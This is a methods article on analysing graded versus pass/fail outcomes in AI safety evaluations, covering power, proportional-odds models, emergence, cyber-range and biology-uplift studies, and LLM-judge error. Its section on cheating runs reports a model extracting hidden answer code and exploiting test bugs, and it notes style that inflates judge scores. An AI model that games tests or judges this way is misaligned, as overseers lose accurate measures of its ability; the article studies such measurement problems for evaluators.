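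The rank test's p-value is slightly higher than the 0.010 from counting refusals because the two versions differ only in how often they refuse. The rank test is more likely to detect a difference when outputs shift along the whole scale. Suppose one version gave 12 refusals, 6 intermediate outputs and 2 cases of full compliance, and the other gave 6, 7 and 7. Fisher's test would give 0.11 for refusals and 0.13 for full compliance, neither of which is significant. The rank test would give 0.031, or 0.040 in its exact version.

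### The proportional-odds model

The *proportional-odds model* expresses the size of a difference in ordered grades as an odds ratio. White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023), in *artcat*, which presents software for planning clinical trials, set out the model for an outcome $Y$ with ordered grades. In the notation of the example, it is

$$\ln\frac{P_A(Y\le k)}{1-P_A(Y\le k)}=\ln\frac{P_B(Y\le k)}{1-P_B(Y\le k)}+\theta\qquad\text{for every boundary }k.$$

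Three grades have two boundaries, one between refusal and partial compliance and one between partial and full compliance. The model assumes that the odds ratio, $e^\theta$, is the same at both.

This assumption fails badly in the example. The odds of refusing are 14 to 6 for version A and 5 to 15 for version B, an odds ratio of 7. The odds of stopping short of full compliance are 18 to 2 for both versions, an odds ratio of 1. The fitted model combines the two into a common odds ratio of 5.0. When the assumption doesn't hold, White and colleagues interpret the common odds ratio as an average effect.

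The average can mislead anyone who uses it to estimate how often a particular grade occurs. The fitted model puts full compliance at 3.6% for version A and 15.6% for version B, although both complied fully in 10% of their outputs. An evaluator relying on the model would conclude that version B is about four times as likely to comply fully. It is therefore worth calculating the odds ratio at each boundary before reporting a common one. For the counts of 12, 6, 2 and 6, 7, 7, the two ratios are 3.5 and 4.8, so a single figure describes them reasonably well.

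The rank test and the proportional-odds model usually agree about significance. According to Quantargo's *popower* page, which documents software by the biostatistician Frank Harrell, the two methods have the same power once the rank test handles ties properly. The model is more flexible because an evaluator can add other variables, such as prompt length, or a random intercept for each prompt.

### Differences without an overall shift

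Rank tests and proportional-odds models both test whether one group's grades are higher overall. Suppose one version of a model gives 2 refusals, 16 partly compliant outputs and 2 compliant ones, while another gives 9, 2 and 9. The first version usually complies partly, while the second usually refuses or complies fully. The ranks add up to 410 for each version, so the rank test gives a p-value of 1, and the proportional-odds model gives a common odds ratio of 1. The Freeman-Halton test, which ignores the order of the grades, gives a p-value of 0.00003.

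Merging the grades would lead to contradictory conclusions. The second version looks safer if we count refusals (9 against 2) but more dangerous if we count full compliance (also 9 against 2). Both differences have a p-value of 0.031.

The table gives the p-values for all three invented datasets.

| Counts (refuses, partly complies, complies) | Fisher, full compliance | Fisher, refusals | Rank test | Freeman-Halton |
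|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4, 2 against 5, 13, 2 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 12, 6, 2 against 6, 7, 7 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.031 | 0.089 |
| 2, 16, 2 against 9, 2, 9 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.00003 |

A rank test is a sensible default when the evaluator expects a change to push outputs in one direction. An unordered test is better if the change might push outputs towards both extremes. Printing the counts for all three outcome categories lets readers check for either pattern.

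### How much a cut costs

The loss has a simple formula when the original scale is fine enough to treat as continuous. Suppose scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a change to the model raises every score by a small amount $\delta$. With $n$ outputs per group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. The expected difference is therefore

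$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2/n}}$$

standard errors from zero.

Now suppose the evaluator records only whether each score is above a cut, and a share $p$ of scores is. Raising every score by $\delta$ increases that share by about $\varphi\delta$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve at the cut. The standard error of the difference between two such shares is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, so the expected difference is

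$$\frac{\varphi\,\delta}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}}$$

standard errors from zero. The required sample size depends on the square of these values. The *relative efficiency* of the cut is the ratio of the squares:

$$\frac{\varphi^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

At the median, $\varphi$ is 0.399 and the efficiency is $0.159/0.25$, or 64%. An evaluator who cuts there needs 1.57 times as many outputs to get the same power. Cuts further from the middle cost much more:

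| Share above the cut | Relative efficiency | Outputs needed, compared with the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 58% | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 7% | 14 times |

Safety evaluators often place the cutoff between categories near the worst end of the scale, because they count only the worst outputs and hope there are few of them.

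Whitehead derived a similar result for ordered grades in 1993. If $p_i$ is the share of outputs with grade $i$ across both groups, the efficiency compared with a continuous scale is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^3.$$

The cubes come from the ties. On a continuous scale, ranks expressed as fractions of the total have a variance of 1/12. When outputs share average ranks, the variance falls to $(1-\sum p_i^3)/12$. In the proportional-odds model, the information each output carries about a small effect is proportional to this variance. For two groups of equal size, the total number of outputs needed is therefore

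$$\frac{12\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\theta^2\left(1-\sum_i p_i^3\right)},$$

where the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% threshold and 80% power.

The efficiency is 75% for two equally common grades, 89% for three, 94% for four and 96% for five. Most of the benefit of having more than two grades therefore comes from the third and fourth. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, likewise say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. The 75% for two grades is higher than the 64% in the table because the proportional-odds model assumes an underlying logistic distribution rather than a normal one.

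The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* works through an example from Whitehead. Doctors rate patients as very good, good, moderate or poor, and the researchers want 90% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.43. They need 187 patients if they keep all four grades. If they merge the four grades into two, the same formula gives about 260 patients for very good versus the rest, 306 for good or better versus the rest, and 800 for poor versus the rest.

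When most outputs have the same grade, using more grades increases statistical power a great deal. In an example on the Quantargo page, with 4,000 patients and an odds ratio of 0.85, the power is 34% when 90% of patients are in one grade and 10% in the other. Moving a tenth of all patients from the larger grade to a new third grade raises the power to 54%, and adding a fourth grade in the same way raises it to 67%. A nearly continuous scale gives 84%.

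Whitehead's formula is accurate only for small effects that are the same at every boundary. White and colleagues developed a method without those restrictions, but for a planned influenza trial with six grades it gave almost the same sample size, 322 patients compared with 320 from Whitehead's formula. The assumption of a common effect matters more than the assumption of a small one. In the first example, Whitehead's formula gives an efficiency of 82% for using all three grades, 75% for counting only refusals and 27% for counting only full compliance. Yet counting refusals captured the whole difference between the versions, which counting full compliance missed entirely.

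### Changes that more data cannot reveal

An evaluator can make up for low efficiency by collecting more outputs, but more outputs won't reveal a change that happens entirely within one merged category. If versions A and B each produced a million outputs with the same proportions, their full-compliance rates would still be identical.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studied this problem for LLM judges whose grades serve as rewards in training. If training doubles every output's distance from the pass mark, failures get worse and passes get better, but no pass-or-fail verdict changes because no output crosses the mark. Cole proved that, if the scores are normally distributed, adding a third grade with its own fixed boundary is enough to detect any such stretching of the scores.

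Cole then simulated 14 of these stretches using models fitted to a judge's scores on mathematics and science problems. All 14 changed the three-grade results but left the pass-or-fail results unchanged. With a stretch of 1.5 times and 1,024 outputs, the power to detect the change was at least 96.5%. This is a best case because the test was given the distributions of grades before and after the stretch. Cole built the stretches artificially and found no perfectly hidden change of this kind in ordinary training.

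Cole recommends at least three grades, such as criterion not met, partly met and fully met, but these still hide changes within a grade. Even with a continuous score, real improvement looks the same as flattery that raises the judge's scores in the same pattern. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as known correct answers.

### Split measurements in psychology and medicine

Most research on dichotomising is about explanatory variables, such as an anxiety score split into "high" and "low". The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be dividing prompts into short and long and comparing their success rates. The efficiency formula is the same in both cases.

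In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated how much statistical efficiency is lost when one of two correlated, normally distributed variables is split into two categories. A researcher needs 84 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but 133 if one variable is split at its average. The efficiency of that split is 64%, and it falls to 44% if the split is made one standard deviation from the average.

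In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) use a simulated sample to show how splitting variables into two categories affects a single study. They drew 50 observations from a population with a correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30 (p = 0.03). It fell to 0.21 (p = 0.15) after a median split of one variable, and to 0.06 (p = 0.78) after median splits of both. The power of such a study is 84% with the full scales, 63% with one split and 45% with two.

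Splitting can also make a variable appear to have an effect when it has none. MacCallum and colleagues built a second dataset in which two explanatory variables were correlated with each other but only one had any effect of its own. An analysis of the full scales gave the other variable an effect of exactly zero. After they split both variables, its effect was significant (p = 0.02). The split version of the first variable no longer captured all of that variable's influence, so the analysis attributed some of it to the second. The same thing could happen to an evaluator who split prompts by both length and difficulty, if longer prompts tended to be harder.

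Researchers split measured variables into categories despite these problems. MacCallum and colleagues checked 958 articles published in three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000 and found at least one split variable in 110 of them. Only 22 of the 110 included any reason for the split.

### Choosing the cut after seeing the results

Trying several cuts and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false positive rate, just as trying several tests does. Three grades can be cut in two places. If the grades are equally common and the sample is large, testing both cuts at the 5% level gives a false positive rate of about 9%.

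Finer scales make the problem worse because they offer more cuts. Harrell warns, on a page for Vanderbilt University Medical Center, that if the best cut gives a p-value of 0.05, the true false positive rate can easily be above 50%. The estimated difference will also be too large, and Altman and Royston add that its confidence interval will be too narrow. They say researchers should never choose a cut this way.

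Cut-offs chosen in this way rarely carry over to new data. Harrell's page cites a review that found 19 different cut-offs for one breast cancer marker. For another marker, 12 studies had used 12 different cut-offs. The studies were hard to compare, and neither marker became a recommended test.

Splitting a variable can strengthen a result by chance, so a stronger result is not evidence that the cut was a good one. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 people from a population with a correlation of 0.30. A median split weakens the correlation in that population, but it strengthened the correlation in 2,430 of the samples. When the true correlation was 0.10, this happened in 4,126 samples.

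Researchers can avoid bias by choosing the cut without using the results of the comparison. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, accepts rules such as three groups of equal size because researchers can specify them before examining the data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* similarly states that a split at the median or another percentile chosen in advance loses information but does not introduce bias.

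### When merging is justified

Merging outcome categories does not always make a test more cautious. For versions A and B, the merged test, which counts refusals, gives a lower p-value than the rank test. Some researchers defend merging because they think a more cautious test makes a significant result more convincing. MacCallum and colleagues reply that nobody would recommend smaller samples or worse measurements for that reason.

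Unreliable grades are a better reason to merge categories. If graders can't consistently distinguish partial from full compliance, merging the two removes the noise in that distinction. On fine scales, though, merging usually makes measurement less reliable. MacCallum and colleagues simulated scores made up of a true value and random error, with a reliability of 0.80 on a scale where 1 means no error. Splitting the scores at the median reduced reliability to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value. The split makes two people just either side of the median look as different as two people at opposite ends of the scale.

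With three grades (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance), whether to merge the last two depends partly on how reliably graders can tell them apart. Suppose half the outputs are refusals and graders choose between partial and full compliance by tossing a coin. Merging is then right, but keeping the grades separate reduces the sample's efficiency by only about 11%. If the distinction is real and the odds ratio is the same at both boundaries, merging also reduces efficiency by about 11%. But if the two models differ only in how often their compliance is full rather than partial, merging hides the whole difference. When the evaluator doesn't know how reliable the grades are, it is safer to keep them separate and report the merged result as well.

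Some methods work poorly when a grade is nearly empty. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026), a study of coronary care, defends thresholds chosen in advance as a compromise when there are too few events to fit a more detailed model. That argument is fair for models that estimate a separate effect at each boundary between grades, but weaker for rank tests and exact tests, which work even if a grade contains only one or two outputs. An evaluator who needs to merge sparse grades can choose which ones by looking at each grade's total across both groups. Exact tests treat those totals as fixed, so this choice does not raise the false positive rate, provided the evaluator hasn't looked at how the grades divide between the groups.

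Merged results are also easier to read. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, guidance for researchers who use a large German health study, lists among the advantages of categories that they are easy to communicate and allow comparison with earlier studies that used the same cut-offs. Comparability is a good reason to report a merged result at the established cut-off, but an evaluator can gain both advantages without discarding the other grades. Three counts per model take up little more space than one, and Altman and Royston point out that grouping can help with presentation but is unnecessary for the analysis.

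A scale sometimes contains a natural division. MacCallum and colleagues give the example of cigarettes smoked per day, where a large group answers zero. Splitting people into smokers and non-smokers reflects a real difference, but it discards the variation among smokers. Refusals can form a similar group when graders score how useful a harmful answer is, because every refusal scores zero. The evaluator can report the refusal rate and then compare the scores of the remaining outputs.

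There is less agreement about splitting a variable when its relationship with another is curved. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) accepts a split in this case, but MacCallum et al. and Cohen reject it because it hides the curve, which other methods can model directly. Their position is more convincing, since comparing two groups can show only whether one is higher than the other.

The strongest reason to merge categories is that a decision depends on one threshold. If only a fully compliant answer would give an attacker something usable, the developer needs to know the rate of full compliance. Versions A and B have the same observed rate, and a significant rank test would not change that. The proportional-odds model would not help either, since its estimates of 3.6% and 15.6% for full compliance come largely from the difference in refusals. The developer should choose the threshold before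 seeing the results. Even then, with 2 fully compliant answers out of 20 for each version, Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −21 to +21 percentage points.

The choice of threshold can also change how large a difference appears. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) asked people to rate on a five-point scale how important it is that AI tools are accurate at work and in personal life. Among the 170 who answered for both, 24.1% chose the top rating for work and 8.8% for personal life, a gap of 15 percentage points. Counting the top two ratings makes the gap 34 points, and counting the top three makes it 24. The paper reports the share giving the top rating because it is easy to interpret and relevant to decisions, but it also analyses the full scale.

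## Graded and pass/fail scoring in published AI evaluations

In several published evaluations, the main finding depended on how researchers divided the outcomes. The oldest and best-known example is the dispute over whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

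Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the apparent suddenness of emergent abilities often came from the scoring. Many tests give a point only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all $L$ digits right is $p^L$. For ten-digit answers, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% when $p$ is 50% to 2.8% when $p$ is 70% and 35% when $p$ is 90%. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. On 50 problems, a model with $p$ at 50% would score zero 95% of the time, and a model with $p$ at 70% would score zero 24% of the time.

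When Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was right, the larger models were better by gradual amounts, as Quanta Magazine describes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the argument in a general form. If $Z_s$ is a continuous score for a model of size $s$ and $\tau$ is the pass mark, the benchmark reports only

$$A_s=P(Z_s>\tau).$$

Suppose the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in model size, and the pass mark is 3 above the smallest model's average. The pass rates for six models, each ten times the size of the last, are 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. The average score rises by the same amount at each step, but the pass rate rises most in the middle steps.

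Two later studies found jumps that finer scoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly they predict text. On the exam benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy began to rise only when the loss fell below a certain point. The probability the models gave to the correct answer followed the same pattern. A third measure, the Brier score, improved before that point but was still no better than random guessing. A continuous metric can therefore improve smoothly while a model still has no useful ability.

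Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. They trained hundreds of models of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that did poorly. The groups remained when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the model's largest prediction error on any part of the answer. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their curve of performance against size jumps when a model happens to land in the better group.

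Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU among 80 versions of a small Qwen model, and it persisted under a continuous loss (p < 0.001). One group scored near 0% because its answers were not in multiple-choice format, so the split may reflect format more than knowledge. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is convincing for the jumps that disappear, and an evaluator can identify those only by calculating the finer score.

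### Steps completed on a cyber range

A pass-or-fail score can also hide progress altogether. On "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, but AISI found that it averaged 16 of the 32 steps. The Wilson interval for its completion rate runs from 0% to 28%. GPT-4o, a much older model, also completed none of its ten, although AISI gave it a smaller token budget.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. All seven came out before Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete "The Last Ones", so a pass/fail score would have been zero for all of them. Using a graded score, AISI found that performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount of progress.

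An average number of steps can mislead too. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten attempts reached all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's 16. Most of the six-step gap between the two models therefore comes from the three completed attempts. A reader who saw only the averages might think that Mythos Preview usually got much further, so the step count for every attempt is worth publishing.

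The number of steps also depends on how the designers divided up the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones and scores each run by the milestones it reaches, so two runs several steps apart can get the same score. Neither scale measures how hard the remaining steps are, so a model that reaches step 16 of 32 may be much less than halfway to being able to complete the attack.

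### AI help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials to model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 had only the internet.

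For the main outcome, participants succeeded only if they completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and a one-sided Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.76. Hong and colleagues had registered a test based on the normal curve but, because so few participants succeeded, switched to Fisher's before they knew which group each result came from.

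The trial could have detected only a very large effect on this outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

They also set a milestone for each task. The table shows how many participants reached the milestone and how many succeeded, calculated from the published rates, differences and ratios.

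| Task | Milestone, AI group (of 77) | Milestone, internet group (of 76) | Success, AI group | Success, internet group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Molecular cloning | 22 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| RNA quantification | 14 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

None of these differences is significant at the 5% level. The difference in cell culture success comes closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), which a count of successes doesn't show.

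In virus production, more of the AI group succeeded than reached the milestone. This was possible because the two were different tests. The milestone required more than 25% of the cells to glow, while success required a certain number of virus copies. Hong and colleagues also lowered the success threshold to a fifth of its original value after the trial. They did so before unblinding, so the change should not bias the comparison, but it does affect the number of successes.

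For a finer measure, Hong and colleagues divided these four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The AI group was ahead at every step except completing molecular cloning. Proportional-odds models estimated the probability that AI help increased the odds of getting further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people appear at every step and an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. Some early steps were also easy to pass, since participants only had to report that they had started a task or request materials, even the wrong ones. In molecular cloning, the AI group made its first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. The proportional-odds assumption also looks doubtful for this task, since the AI group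 led by 22 to 18 at the milestone but trailed by 12 to 14 at completion.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to the pass-or-fail results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1 (no effect), and the estimated probability that the true ratio is above 1 was 85.5%. For completing the three core tasks, the model's estimate was 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from tasks in which the AI group did better. This is reasonable if AI help has similar effects on different tasks, but the cloning results give some reason to doubt that it does.

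Based on the finer outcomes, it is fairly likely that the models helped beginners start tasks and get further with them. These outcomes don't show whether that help leads to more completed work, which matters most for judging the danger. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt and could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI help on a single task from the effects of these design features.

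### Runs in which the model cheats

Some outcomes, such as cheating, don't fit on a scale from failure to success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

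Suppose a model solves a task honestly in three of ten runs, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR calculated the model's time horizon in all three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
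| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The choice matters more here than sampling error, since the interval in the first row excludes both of the other estimates. It also changes the model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would be far above both.

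METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This measures how often the model completes tasks by permitted means, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks on which it cheated. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to obtain a passing score, which is a different skill. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The exclusion also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model, and this is why the second interval is so wide.

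METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded instead from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. With a model like this one, evaluators should publish the number of cheating runs for each task, so readers can apply the rule that suits their question.

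### Why one cutoff hides a stretch

Cole's analysis of LLM judges gives a mathematical account of what a pass mark hides. In his model, a judge has an unreported score for each output $i$ on each criterion $j$:

$$S_{ij}=\lambda_j\theta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a factor that affects all the criteria, such as general quality, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly criterion $j$ depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation specific to that criterion. $\theta_i$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are normally distributed. The output passes if its score is above a fixed cutoff $\tau_j$.

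If the scores on one criterion have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the pass rate is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $x$. The pass rate depends only on how many standard deviations separate the cutoff from the mean. Now suppose training multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by $d$. Both $\tau-\mu$ and $\sigma$ become $d$ times as large, so $d$ cancels and the pass rate stays the same.

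A third grade adds a second cutoff. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the positions of the two cutoffs in standard deviations from the mean, which an evaluator can work out from the shares of outputs with each grade. Then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{a_2-a_1}.$$

The cutoffs are fixed, so any change in the spread of the scores changes the grade shares. For example, suppose the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an output partly meets the criterion above 0 and fully meets it above 0.5. Stretching the scores by 1.5 times around the upper cutoff gives:

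| | Not met | Partly met | Fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stretch | 50.0% | 19.1% | 30.9% |
| After the stretch | 56.6% | 12.5% | 30.9% |

If the evaluator merges the first two grades, the failure rate is 69.1% in both rows.

Cole simulated 14 stretches using outputs from a small Qwen model during training on mathematics problems (MATH) and university science problems (SciBench). A larger Qwen model judged every output on seven criteria, and Cole stretched the scores on one criterion at a time. With three grades, stretching the fitted model's scores by 1.5 times moved 2.3% to 11.5% of the probability to different combinations of grades on MATH, and 2.5% to 11.2% on SciBench. Stretching the actual scores instead moved 7% to 28% of the three-grade distribution.

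These shifts are hard to detect in a small set. Cole's power of at least 96.5% was a best case with 1,024 outputs. Scaling his weakest result down with a normal approximation gives power of about 29% for 100 outputs and 19% for 50. An evaluator with 50 outputs should still keep the third grade, but can't conclude from similar grade counts that no stretch occurred.

The result also depends on the scores following a normal curve. If they don't, a second cutoff limits which changes can go undetected, but some stretching of the scores could still be missed. The cutoffs must also stay fixed, and each extra grade adds another cutoff to keep stable. Cole found that the judge's apparent cutoffs drifted during training by much more than chance would explain.

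### Changes that no finer scale reveals

Cole treats ordinary improvement as a change in the average or spread of the shared factor $\theta$. On MATH and SciBench, this predicted how grades changed during training better than assuming no change, though the remaining errors were well above sampling noise. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations judged on four criteria, it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks may be so varied that models improve on one criterion at a time. This result doesn't affect the argument about stretching, which doesn't rely on the shared factor, but his conclusions about which changes look like ordinary improvement do, so they may not apply to HealthBench.

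If a model learns a style that raises its score on every criterion in proportion to $\lambda_j$, the scores have exactly the distribution they would have if the shared factor had risen, so even a continuous score can't distinguish the two. Cole constructed two cases from the MATH data, one with a real gain and one in which the shared factor fell while the style made up the difference. His model predicts that accuracy on the problems would differ by 18 percentage points between the two cases, yet each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades on the seven criteria was as common in one case as in the other.

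## Mistakes by the graders who assign the categories

Every test described so far treats the recorded grades as correct. But people and LLM judges both put some outputs in the wrong category, and an exact test doesn't correct for this. Mistakes that are equally common for both models make a real difference look smaller, and mistakes that are more common for one model can make the models look different when they aren't.

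### Equal error rates

Suppose a judge decides whether each output complies with a harmful request. Its *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of compliant outputs that it labels compliant. Its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of non-compliant outputs that it labels non-compliant. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the recorded rate $p$ for a model whose true rate is $\theta$:

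$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)=(1-q_0)+\theta\,(q_1+q_0-1).$$

In the middle expression, the first term counts the compliant outputs that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. If the judge has the same error rates for models A and B, then $1-q_0$ cancels when we subtract one recorded rate from the other:

$$p_A-p_B=(\theta_A-\theta_B)(q_1+q_0-1).$$

The factor $q_1+q_0-1$ is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

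A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 has a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.7. If the true compliance rates are 60% and 30%, the expected recorded rates are 52% and 31%, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 21. By the usual large-sample formula, detecting the true difference with 80% power takes about 40 outputs per model with perfect labels and about 83 with this judge. If the models are equally compliant, the expected recorded difference is still zero, so a valid test keeps its false positive rate.

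The judge's errors distort comparisons more when the behaviour is rare. If two models misbehave at true rates of 1% and 5%, the same judge records rates of 10.7% and 13.5%. The second model misbehaves five times as often as the first, but its recorded rate is only about a quarter higher. More than 90% of the outputs that the judge flags for the first model are false alarms.

### Error rates that differ between models

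A judge may find one model's style harder to assess. Suppose two models each comply in 10 of 50 outputs, and the judge catches 8 of the 10 for both. Its specificity is 0.9 for the first model but 0.6 for the second, so it adds 4 false alarms to the first model's count and 16 to the second's. The recorded counts are 12 and 24 of 50, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.021, a significant difference even though the models comply equally often. Collecting more outputs makes this false finding more likely. With these error rates, Fisher's test would find a significant difference in roughly 60% of studies with 50 outputs per model, and in almost all studies with 200.

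Gaps this large between models do occur. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen by the known answers, but 12.7 points less accurate by the judge's labels (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). On mathematics questions the two models were almost equally accurate, but Gemma again scored significantly lower on the raw labels.

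One remedy is to solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+\hat q_0-1}{\hat q_1+\hat q_0-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. In the first example, the formula corrects a recorded rate of 52% to the true rate, $(0.52+0.9-1)/0.7=60\%$. But because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies every error in the estimates.

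Sharing one calibration set between models requires fewer labels, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the shared correction moved the estimate further from the truth, to 33 points behind. Calibrating separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and weakening claims when J is low or differs between models.

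### What agreement with people shows

Many researchers check a judge against people on a sample of outputs and then report an agreement figure. The simplest is the share of outputs with matching labels, but some matches happen by chance. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label, then

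$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose people label 5 of 100 outputs harmful and the judge labels 4 harmful, but only one output is on both lists. They agree on 93 outputs. Chance alone would produce 91.4% agreement, so kappa is 0.19. A judge that labelled every output safe would have higher raw agreement (95%) but a kappa of zero.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa, because kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates. With two categories, PABAK is $2p_o-1$, so the judge that calls everything safe would score 0.90. Sensitivity is more informative for rare behaviour. The judge in the example caught one of the five harmful outputs, but five are too few for a good estimate (Wilson interval 4% to 62%).

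Raw agreement can look much better than kappa even when the behaviour isn't rare. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between pairs of answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. These two figures imply chance agreement of about 71%, which requires one verdict to be far more common than the others, so the paper can't be right to attribute the gap to a balanced mix of verdicts.

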